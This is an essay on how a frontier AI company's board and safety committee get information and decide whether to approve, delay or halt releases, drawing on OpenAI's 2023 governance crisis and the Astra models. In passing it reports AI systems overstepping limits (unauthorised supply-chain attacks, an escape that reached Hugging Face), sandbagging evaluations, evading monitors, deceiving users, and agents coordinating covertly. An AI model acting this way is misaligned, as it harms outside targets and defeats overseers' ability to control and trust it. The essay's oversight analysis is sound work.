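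*Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), written before the final amendment, describes New York's reporting deadline as running from the developer's determination that an incident has occurred. If the final law works that way, a company could gain time by delaying the determination. An escalation trigger based on a possible duty to report avoids this problem because it applies as soon as someone asks whether an incident must be reported.

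The board can help decide whether a doubtful case must be reported, what the company tells the authorities and what work should stop in the meantime, but it can't lawfully withhold a report that the law requires. Management has little excuse for waiting until an investigation is complete. California's reporting form asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, and the developer can amend the report later. New York's form asks for the same four items, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

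SB 53 also creates a routine occasion to involve directors. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. A board committee could require management to share each summary with the committee before sending it to the state.

These deadlines concern reporting. Staff on call should pause the dangerous activity without waiting for a meeting, and the committee can then decide whether it may resume. According to Business Today, when OpenAI later replayed the records of the July attack through its new monitoring, the first alert came more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Directors told within 12 hours of such an alert would have had at least 18 hours to intervene.

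### An invented example: 200 alerts a week

In an invented example, a developer's monitoring produces 200 alerts a week, or 800 in four weeks. Staff confirm 5% of these, or 40, as real problems, and the company sorts them into three levels.

| Level | Condition | Cases in four weeks | Who hears, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model tried something forbidden, but the barriers held | 34 | The team's manager within 24 hours; the committee sees only the total |
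| 2 | A model escaped containment but stayed inside the company's systems, a known fault returned, or a monitor was off | 5 | The head of safety within 4 hours; the committee in its monthly papers |
| 3 | A model affected someone outside the company, or the law may require a report | 1 | The chief executive and the committee's chair within 4 hours; the other members within 12 |

Six cases reach the committee individually each month, five in its papers and one as an urgent notice. At ten minutes each, they would take an hour of a meeting, which part-time directors can manage.

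Now suppose the company changes one threshold so that every loss of containment counts as level 3. Three of the five level 2 cases are losses of containment, so urgent notices rise from one to four every four weeks, or from 13 to 52 a year.

The 39 extra notices are worthwhile only if some of those escapes are worse than they first look. Suppose two of them had reached an outside system and staff initially missed this. Under the original rule, the chair might read about such a case weeks later, after several legal deadlines had passed, whereas under the new one the chair hears within four hours and can ask whether anyone has checked for outside effects. That is about 20 extra notices for each serious case caught early, which seems reasonable for short notices about escaped models.

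The trade-off gets worse if the company tells the chair about every alert that staff can't dismiss within 30 minutes. If that is one alert in ten, the chair receives 80 notices every four weeks, or nearly three a day. A director with another job would soon start skimming them and could miss the one that mattered, because it would look much like the rest. A 30-minute rule is better suited to engineers on call, who can pause a run and restart it later.

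Raising the level 3 threshold to require proof of damage to an outsider might reduce the chair's urgent notices to two or three a year. But the company would often have to wait for the victim to supply that proof, and the victim might discover the intrusion before the company's directors heard of it.

None of these settings catches mistakes among the 760 alerts that staff dismissed. If staff were wrong about 1% of those, seven or eight real problems would go unreported every four weeks. Someone outside the team could re-examine 50 randomly chosen dismissed alerts in each period. At that error rate, the check would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one mistake in one period, and nearly 80% over three. The committee should also ask about any sharp fall in the share of alerts that staff confirm, say from 5% to 1%. The monitoring may have started producing more false alarms, or staff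 may have become too quick to dismiss real ones.

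## Getting information to the board, and acting when it is withheld

Directors supervise managers largely with information that those managers supply. Escalation triggers reduce this dependence but don't remove it, because someone who works for management still has to notice that a case meets the trigger and report it. Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2018 to 2023, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that she was at first cautiously optimistic about the organisation's nonprofit structure. But that structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed, and she said the directors came to have "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reported.

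A board can be misinformed even when nobody lies. Suppose testers see a model try to get around its restrictions in 3 of 100 trials. Their manager writes that failures were rare, the head of safety writes that testing found nothing to block a release, and the chief executive tells the directors that the model passed. Each summary is defensible, but the directors never learn about the three trials. Omissions like this are much harder for directors to question than statements they doubt.

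### Sources other than the chief executive

A standing briefing is a report that management owes the committee on fixed dates, whether or not anything has happened. It mainly guards against managers forgetting to report something or holding back bad news until a better moment. It works best if the questions stay the same: which models went into use since the last meeting, which reviews staff skipped or cut short, and which faults came back. A named executive should sign the answers, including negative ones such as "no model went into use without review". Someone who would leave an awkward fact out of a presentation may be less willing to sign a false statement, and directors have clearer grounds to act on a false statement than on an omission.

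Directors can check summaries against the raw evaluation results. They don't have time to read every result, but they can choose one evaluation per meeting and trace it from the testers' records to the sentence in the board's papers. They will usually need the testers' help, because a score means little without an explanation of what the test could have missed. Former OpenAI director Helen Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", which Robertson and Lopatto took to mean that there is no clear-cut way to test for safety. Directors should talk to the testers without executives in the room, and the testers should be free to contact the committee first.

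The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) also has to know whom to ask. In August 2026 OpenAI denied a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team, according to an update to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026). A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Whether or not the team still exists, senior staff in separate groups are now responsible for the different risks. If the SSC hears only from Jain, it gets the whole picture from one person who works for management. Hearing from each research leader as well would let it notice when their accounts differ from hers.

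The SSC's chair has the right to observe company meetings, so he can hear what the company's directors hear. This right would not have helped with the launch of ChatGPT, because the people who say they were not informed about it were directors themselves.

A committee with its own staff would have more time and more independence. If five part-time members each spent two days a month on the work, they would have ten working days between them, and one full-time analyst would add about twenty. The analyst could read the evaluations, sit in on safety meetings and tell members which questions to ask. The committee would have to control the analyst's pay and career prospects, because someone on loan from the safety department will eventually go back to the managers they have been checking on. A small outside staff would still know less than the people who built the model, so the committee would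 need to hear from those people too.

Outside evaluators can test a model or investigate an accident, but if management chooses the evaluator, sets the questions and receives the draft, the directors are getting another management report. The committee should therefore hire the evaluator, approve the questions and receive the findings at the same time as management. It should also see any passages that management asks the evaluator to change. Even then, management controls access to the models, and an evaluator who hopes for more work has a reason to soften criticism. It helps if the evaluator can publish its findings. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in August 2026, so directors could compare it with the company's own report.

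### Anonymous reports and California's quarterly rule

Employees are often the first to know that their company has skipped a test, but they may fear for their jobs. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) reproduces the wording. An employee may use the process after forming a good-faith belief that the information shows one of two things: that the company's activities present a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's rules for frontier developers. The company must then:

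- update the person every month on its investigation and on what it has done in response;
- share "the disclosures and responses" with its officers and directors "at least once each quarter".

If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company has no duty to share it with that person. But the statute doesn't forbid sharing it, so a careful company would add its own prohibition.

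The phrase "the disclosures" suggests that directors should see the reports themselves, not just a count or a summary. But with quarterly sharing, directors may not see a report for three months if it arrives the day after they receive the latest batch. By then the employee who filed it could have had two monthly updates from the company. A board can set itself a shorter deadline, for example by having the system send each report to the committee's chair on the day it arrives.

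Executives also receive the reports, because the rule covers officers. If an employee criticises a project without accusing anyone, the report will probably reach the executive who runs it. A detailed report can identify its author if only four people saw the test it describes. The statute forbids retaliation. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company needs "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. That helps the employee in court, perhaps years later, but may not reassure someone who is deciding whether to report.

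The law also lets only a select group of employees use the anonymous channel, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. The statute protects those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections while considering the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A salesperson who learned that a customer had received an untested model would probably not be covered, nor would a contractor who tested models. A company can still open its channel to both.

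The statute refers to the directors of the developer. If OpenAI Group counts as the developer, the reports go to its board and not automatically to the OpenAI Foundation's board, where the SSC sits. Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, should still see them, because OpenAI's memorandum with California entitles him to whatever the company's directors receive about safety.

### What OpenAI's directors say nobody told them

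Toner and Shivon Zilis, another former director, both said the board heard nothing from management before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Toner had made broader accusations before the trial, in a podcast that Fortune (2024) quoted. She said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had for years made the board's job difficult by "withholding information, misrepresenting things that were happening at the company" and sometimes lying outright. In her deposition she concluded more narrowly that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

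There is better evidence that the board wasn't told about ChatGPT's launch beforehand than there is about why. Boards don't approve every product, and a chief executive could honestly have thought that this launch didn't need the directors' attention. The directors' complaint is stronger if they had asked to be told about such launches than if they had only assumed they would be.

Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India is a different kind of failure, because OpenAI had a Deployment Safety Board to review new models and Microsoft went ahead without it. Rosie Campbell, the former safety employee who described the test in court, saw little danger in the model itself. But according to TechCrunch, the test was one of the red flags that led the directors to remove Altman. It is less clear when Altman learned of the test, or how the directors did. A simple rule requiring the chair of the internal review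 body to write to the directors whenever a model reaches users without the body's approval would have covered this case.

The third dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a later model. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared the model to bypass the Deployment Safety Board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts that when a lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Murati took part in the conversation, so she is a good witness to what Altman said, but her testimony doesn't prove that the model skipped the review. In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was both a director and the chief scientist, had accused Altman of lying about the same matter. Under oath, he admitted that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the Deployment Safety Board, or whether Altman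 had wanted it to.

Altman testified, "I was not trying to deceive the Board," and said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings", according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He acknowledged a breakdown of trust and "a big difference of opinion". When Musk's lawyer asked about McCauley's charge that he had created a "toxic culture of lying", he replied that he was not aware of it in those words. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quotes him as calling himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". These answers address his motives and character more than particular events. He may still have told directors too little without meaning to deceive them, which would also have left the board unable to do its job.

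If the witnesses are right about what happened, fairly ordinary arrangements might have informed the directors sooner.

| What the directors needed to know | What might have told them | How it could still have failed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT was about to launch | A list of launches that management must report beforehand | Managers might not have thought the launch belonged on the list |
| A model was in use in India without review | A duty on the review body's chair to report every bypass | The chair might not know what a partner is doing |
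| The lawyers' view on GPT-4 Turbo | A copy of their written advice | Lawyers may give advice only in conversation |
| Senior executives distrusted Altman | Regular private meetings between directors and executives | Executives might fear that Altman would find out |

### The evidence behind the removal

The directors eventually heard from senior executives, but in secret. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, records Sutskever's sworn testimony that he had thought about proposing Altman's removal for at least a year but considered it impossible while most directors were "obviously friendly" with Altman. After several directors left for various reasons, the board consisted of Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman, Sutskever and three independent directors: Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

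After discussions with Sutskever, the independent directors asked him for supporting screenshots. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo. He wrote a 52-page memo, accusing Altman on the first page of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. Sutskever thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

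Sutskever, the chief scientist, felt he had to warn his fellow directors by disappearing email, so he evidently had no reporting channel he trusted. Secrecy also weakened the evidence, because checking it would have meant talking to more people. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo alleged that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run, for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also didn't speak to Jason Kwon, whose opinion on the Deployment Safety Board Altman had allegedly misrepresented. It "didn't occur" to him to question the people the memo named.

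The memo suggested that the board talk to certain employees. Sutskever didn't know whether anyone had done so, and he couldn't remember discussing it with the other directors. Looking back, he called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". He also said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

His evidence needs some caution too. He had founded a competing AI company by the time he testified, but he still owned a stake in OpenAI and believed it was probably paying his legal fees. His admissions about the memo are the most credible part of his testimony, because they count against his own decision.

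The directors had some basis for their central worry. Murati later confirmed under oath that she thought Altman had misled her, and McCauley and Toner said that they had been poorly informed. The directors probably had enough evidence to justify an urgent inquiry and to stop relying on Altman's word alone, but much less that they could show to a sceptical employee or investor.

### Five days in November 2023

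On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples. According to Lopatto (2026), Altman testified that he told the directors, "If this is the decision, this is a terrible way to execute it", and they answered that it was too late to stop it.

The board made Murati interim chief executive. According to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, Toner testified that Murati and Sutskever had supplied the documents behind the decision, and the evidence shows that Murati at first privately supported the removal while discussing Altman's possible return with him. Khaleej Times reported that Murati testified she wanted Altman to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She feared the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".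 When Altman texted her to ask whether things were going in a good or bad direction, she answered "Sam this is very bad", according to Fortune (2026). The board soon replaced her with an outsider, Emmett Shear.

Employees mostly sided with Altman. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling staff to say there had been "an evil coup". More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year and offered to hire them. Sutskever told the lawyers that he hadn't expected employees to "feel strongly either way".

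He also described a meeting at which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that allowing the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Her reply is defensible as a statement of a charity's purpose, since a charity's directors serve its mission and not the survival of a business, but it could hardly have reassured people who were deciding whether to resign. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever objected, and the talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

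Within five days of removing Altman, the board agreed to bring him back. Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Campbell testified that she worried the replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

### The law firm's review

A special committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed many people, including Sutskever. He knew of no reason to doubt the two directors' independence, but said he was too far removed from the investigation to judge it.

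In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of the findings but kept the report private. According to the summary, the board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The summary attributed the removal to a loss of trust, not to concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. OpenAI has relied on this conclusion since, including in its response to Toner's podcast.

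That can be reconciled with TechCrunch's report that the India test contributed to the removal if the directors objected less to the danger of a particular model than to what management told them about reviews. A board that can't trust reports about safety can't tell whether the products are safe. The full report might show how WilmerHale treated the Deployment Safety Board episodes. Without it, outsiders can't compare the firm's findings with the testimony that Murati, Toner and McCauley later gave.

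A company has some good reasons to keep such a report private. Witnesses speak more freely if they don't expect to be quoted publicly, and publication can weaken the confidentiality of legal advice. But OpenAI could have published a longer account that left out names and gave a finding on each disputed approval. The summary protected Altman's position but gave employees little help in judging whether the board's complaint was true.

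### Removal as a sanction

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the dismissal lasted only a few days because employees could leave together, Microsoft offered to hire them, and the directors had not prepared a successor who both wanted the job and supported the decision. None of this depended on whether the board was right about Altman's honesty. A future board could face the same pressure after dismissing a chief executive for releasing a model against its orders, although a clear breach of a written order would be easier to explain than a pattern of poor candour.

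The directors also used their strongest sanction first and investigated afterwards. A board that suspects its chief executive of withholding information has several earlier steps available:

1. Demand the missing information in writing, with a deadline.
2. Arrange direct reports from the safety staff, so that the board no longer relies on the chief executive for them.
3. Appoint outside investigators who answer to the independent directors, and order the company to preserve its records.
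4. Take particular decisions, such as releases, away from the chief executive until the investigation ends.
5. Suspend or dismiss the chief executive, with an agreed successor and a prepared explanation.

Each step gives management a chance to put things right and gives the board better evidence for the next step. The main drawback is that the chief executive finds out early and can organise support. Sutskever feared this, and the speed of Altman's return suggests he had reason to. But although secrecy let the directors avoid a fight before the decision, they faced a worse one afterwards and had no investigation to cite.

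It is unclear whether a fuller explanation would have saved the decision, but it would have given employees something to weigh against their loyalty to Altman. Murati asked for one, and a specific account of a bypassed safety review might have made some signatories hesitate. It could also have shown that the board's complaint was about its ability to supervise the company, which people had to guess from the board's one sentence about candour.

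But the directors had little they could safely publish. Their main source had given them screenshots in confidence and was now running the company. Several allegations were second-hand, and Altman could have attacked the weakest to discredit the rest. Employees who owned shares also stood to lose a lot of money if OpenAI collapsed, regardless of what Altman had told the board. A fuller account would probably have given the directors some time, but probably not enough to keep Altman out. A completed investigation and a willing successor would have helped more.

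OpenAI's SSC relies less on the power to dismiss executives than the old board did. Its power to require safeguards rests partly on the company's agreement with California, so the state could go to court if management defied the committee. But the committee and the state can enforce an order only if they find out that management has ignored it.

### What the trial decided

Most of this testimony came from the trial, which did not resolve whether it was true. Musk claimed that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, KTVU reported. Musk said he would appeal.

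No court has found that Altman misled the directors, or cleared him of it. The verdict also didn't settle whether GPT-4 Turbo skipped its review or whether the board was right to act in 2023. The trial testimony is stronger evidence than press interviews because the witnesses testified under oath and OpenAI's lawyers could challenge them, but it is not a court finding. The same is true of evidence in OpenAI's favour. Kolter testified that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety, but he joined the board in August 2024 and had no direct experience of how the company treated the earlier directors.

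### Does the Safety and Security Committee have staff?

The current argument about information at OpenAI concerns the SSC's own resources. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that it had found no public evidence of anyone employed to help the Foundation oversee the company. Its case rests on several observations:

- The SSC's members are all part-time directors.
- The Foundation's known hires work on grants or general operations, and it made its first full-time ones only in March 2026.
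- It had not appointed a chief executive.
- OpenAI has not published the agreement under which the company provides the Foundation with staff and other support.

The campaign also cites Taylor's testimony. A lawyer asked him whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, and he indicated that it didn't. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

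Taylor's answer is limited evidence because the question was about research, and a committee can have an analyst and a lawyer without doing any research of its own. Still, it is odd that the chairman of both boards described the nonprofit without mentioning its power to halt a release. The lack of a public record isn't conclusive either, since OpenAI may have assigned employees to the committee without announcing it. Not For Private Gain allows for this by rating the company only "potentially noncompliant" with its duty to provide resources.

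OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered the criticism about staff directly. The closest thing to a reply is Kolter's testimony that about 200 people at the company work on safety. He also said the SSC had met no resistance when it used its authority, and that some of its requests for more data had delayed models. This suggests the committee can get information when it asks. But those 200 people work for management, and a committee without its own staff may not know what to ask for.

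The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face makes the dispute somewhat more urgent. As early as May, OpenAI employees had noticed agents from separate test environments communicating on an improvised message board, but they didn't understand its significance. In June, staff investigating suspicious agent activity advised that the company did not have to stop the evaluation behind it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC heard about either episode before the attack. An analyst who read the incident reports every week might have told the directors about both, or might have misjudged them as the company's own staff did.

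Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose how it informed the SSC of these incidents, and to give figures for the money, people and technology it provides to the committee. A headcount alone wouldn't be enough; OpenAI would also have to explain who hires these people and whether they can see test results before management summarises them.

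## Deciding whether to approve, delay or halt a release

Even a well-informed committee has to decide with incomplete evidence and a launch date approaching. It first needs to know whether it must review a release. OpenAI (2025) described its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) as overseeing "major model releases", so someone has to decide which releases are major. The dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo was exempt from internal review shows why that decision should be in writing. If anyone claims an exemption, the committee's chair should receive the claim, the reasons for it and the approver's name.

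### What the committee should receive, and when

The papers should let a director trace the argument for release back to its evidence. They should include:

- the exact decision management wants: which version of the model, for which users, with which tools, from what date;
- test results for dangerous capabilities, including any tests that staff planned but did not run;
- a description of each safeguard, with the results of the most serious attempts to break it;
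- the advice of internal reviewers, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and any dissents;
- outside testers' findings in their own words;
- a plan for restricting or withdrawing the model if something goes wrong.

Part-time directors need time to read all this, ask questions and get answers while they can still stop the launch. For a major model, management could give notice six weeks ahead, send draft results three weeks ahead and deliver final papers a week before the committee meets. These intervals are suggestions, and a small update would need less time.

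Much of the evidence is available early enough for the board to consider it. More than 100 outside testers worked on successive versions of GPT-4o for several months before its launch, according to OpenAI's account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Evidence on the final version is harder to get in time, because engineers may keep changing a model until shortly before launch. The board papers should therefore identify the version that staff tested and list the tests they repeated after each later change.

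OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and released the model two days later. The SSC may have seen results weeks earlier, since the company had publicly raised the possibility on 7 August. If it had not, two days would have been far too short for it to review the evidence.

### Who has to prove what

Management should have to show that a model is safe enough, so that doubt leads to a delay. If the committee had to show that the model is dangerous, doubt would lead to a release, because directors who can't run their own tests could almost never prove danger.

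*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. "Safe enough" means that a system poses no unacceptable risk, which is a lower standard than no risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) draws on industries where failures can kill people and safety cases are an established technique. Its worked example covers two hazards: a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that deceptively appears to share its developers' aims. Directors without technical training can use this approach by asking, for each hazard, what would prevent it and how anyone knows that the prevention works.

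The people who write a safety case usually want the release, and a well-written case can distract directors from a missing test. The committee should ask someone outside the project to write the best argument against release, and should read the two together.

Some questions are useful for almost any model:

1. What is the worst thing this model could plausibly do, or help someone do, and which safeguard would stop it?
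2. What happened when skilled people tried to defeat that safeguard?
3. Which results would have stopped this release, and did anyone write them down before the tests?
4. Could the model have behaved well because it recognised that it was in a test?
5. Which reviewers or testers would vote against release, and why?
6. How quickly could the company withdraw the model?
7. What would we learn by waiting two weeks?

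The third question matters because a bad result is easy to explain away once a launch date is fixed. The sixth is simple to answer for some releases, because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers but can't recall weights that others have downloaded.

### Five possible outcomes

| Outcome | When it fits | What the committee should specify | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
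| Approve | The case is convincing and the remaining doubts are small | The version, users and tools it covers | Staff treat it as covering later changes |
| Approve with conditions | Limits on access or use would make the risk acceptable | Each condition, and what happens if management breaks it | The model is already in use when a condition fails |
| Ask for more evidence | A test could change the decision | The question, and which answers would settle it | The request drags on without anyone deciding |
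| Delay | The model has a known fault that staff can repair | What must be true before release | A fixed date arrives before the repair does |
| Refuse | No available safeguard makes the risk acceptable | Whether internal use must stop too | Management returns with nearly the same model under a new name |

Approving a release with conditions is the most tempting choice because it lets everyone agree. Conditions suit limits that engineers can build into the product before launch, such as blocking certain uses. They are a poor fit when staff promise to finish an essential safeguard after launch, because withdrawing a model from paying customers is much harder than postponing its release.

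### What Kolter's testimony shows

The best evidence of the SSC's practice is the testimony its chair, Zico Kolter, gave in court on 12 May 2026. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the committee had formally requested a delay twice. Many other times it had asked for information or more data "prior to final review", and these requests had also held up a model. He said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority. Six months earlier, he had declined to tell O'Brien whether it had ever halted or altered a release.

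By this account, requests for evidence delayed releases more often than formal decisions did. This is to be expected of a committee that takes its reviews seriously, because directors who are unsure should ask before they object. Management also finds a request for data easier to accept than an order. But a request can delay a release without anyone formally deciding to delay it, and without the committee stating what worried it.

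Management may not have pushed back because it accepts the committee's authority, or because the committee asked only for delays that management was willing to accept. Not For Private Gain cites this testimony in rating OpenAI "compliant" with the clause that lets the SSC require safeguards. That rating seems generous, because the testimony doesn't show what happens when management refuses a request.

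In his published answers, Kolter does not say which models the committee delayed, why, or for how long. He also does not say how the committee decided that its concerns had been met, or how many releases it reviewed in total. Without that total, readers cannot tell whether two formal delays are a large or small share of its reviews. The requests all came before Astra, but it is unclear whether they came before or after October 2025, when the agreement with California set out the committee's power to halt a release.

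### GPT-6 Astra: a Critical model released with restrictions

In early August, OpenAI could not yet rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws unaided, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

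OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, describes the test results that settled the matter. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, and during the test found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it took control of a computer through a well-protected browser that had only opened a web page.

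To justify releasing Astra anyway, OpenAI had to address two dangers: criminals using the model, and the model causing harm by itself. On the first, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. On the second, staff gave the models very hard tasks and left opportunities to cheat by attacking nearby systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI added monitoring that can stop a task and initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

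A director would have had good reason to ask further questions. Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve of the trick requests, although other safeguards might have caught those. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, also reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI pointed out that these results came mostly from tests that pushed the model to evade, but they still concern one of the safeguards the release relied on.

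The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, got much less reassuring results before the release. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, Astra carried out an unauthorised software supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some tests, Astra continued after the testers had told it that such targets were off limits. OpenAI's usual safeguards were turned off, and the model may have detected that the tasks were simulated.

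The two tests used different tasks, so these results don't contradict OpenAI's. But directors who saw only OpenAI's test would have concluded that Astra stays within its limits better than Sol, and those who saw only the institute's would have concluded the opposite. A committee should see both and ask which test is closer to how customers will use the model.

No public source establishes whether the SSC reviewed Astra, approved its release, proposed the restrictions or asked for any of the delays. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the *Safety overview* mentions the committee. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) and The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* rely on executives for their accounts of the decision. Given its powers, the committee probably did review Astra, which was OpenAI's first Critical model.

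### GPT-6.1 Astra: a model held back

OpenAI had planned to put a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users what it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, cites reports that the model was more deceptive than earlier versions.

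Jain described a trade-off between keeping to limits and "avoiding laziness". A model has to persist past the first obstacle to be useful, but if it never gives up, it may bypass a barrier that somebody put there on purpose. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessors, which makes OpenAI's decision to give it up more impressive, because customers would have noticed the improvement.

None of these reports shows a role for the SSC, but the public statements don't rule one out. Staff may have stopped the model before it reached the committee, which would suggest a healthy process, since directors should rarely have to catch what engineers miss. Alternatively, the committee may have asked for the data that exposed the problem, or made clear that it would refuse consent.

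Jain said OpenAI has an "extremely high bar" for safety and alignment, but did not give a score that a model must reach. GPT-6 Astra had repeatedly gone beyond its authorised scope in the British tests, and OpenAI released it. The company may have had good evidence that its successor was worse, or that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards made up for the fault. Without the standard and the scores, outsiders can't tell why GPT-6 Astra passed and its successor did not.

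Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. Giving the SSC a larger role would only partly address this objection. It would move the decision away from executives, who are also responsible for revenue, but the directors would still belong to the organisation that built the model.

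### No written safeguards for Critical models

The framework OpenAI used for Astra had a gap at the highest level. Under its 2023 version, OpenAI could release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead describes a system that starts from what a model can do. Before release, a model with High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development.

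OpenAI's 2025 framework did not specify which safeguards would be sufficient for a Critical model. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI justified this omission by planning to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI then rated Astra Critical without making the update. The campaign concludes that the company was improvising its protections when it needed them, which a framework is supposed to prevent. The campaign also reads the framework as requiring OpenAI to stop developing a model once it is judged Critical. OpenAI paused only some of the work, and restarted its largest training run four days before announcing the rating.

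On 7 August OpenAI described its Preparedness Framework as a guide for spotting new capabilities "and then planning" what to do as they emerged. It had taken this approach in June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to revise the framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security across both training and deployment. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the revision was already under way.

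In April 2025, OpenAI could have set standards for safeguards without choosing the technology, since a detailed list might have been out of date by August 2026. For example, it could have limited how often skilled attackers may get past the safeguards, or how long a monitor may take to stop a dangerous action. If a company waits to set standards until a model is ready, the people who want to release it will help decide what counts as safe enough. That leaves the SSC with no agreed standard to hold them to on the most dangerous models.

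OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised framework by early November. The link in *Path to Astra* still led to the April 2025 version, and the company was still working on new rules at the end of September. OpenAI's *Safety*, a list of its safety posts, shows no new framework between 7 October and 9 November, although it includes an updated specification for model behaviour and a system card for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra. A board could prevent a repetition by barring the release of any model that reaches a level with no written safeguards until the committee has approved some.

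### An invented example: does a two-week delay pay?

Suppose a model is ready for launch, but its testers want two more weeks for one extra test. In this invented example:

- there is a 2% chance that the model has a hidden flaw, which would cause a severe failure costing $5 billion to everyone affected;
- each week of delay costs $20 million in lost revenue and lost benefits to users, so two weeks cost $40 million;
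- the test catches the flaw 80% of the time if it exists, and raises a false alarm for 10% of sound models;
- after an alarm, engineers need six more weeks, at a cost of $120 million, to repair the flaw or establish that there isn't one.

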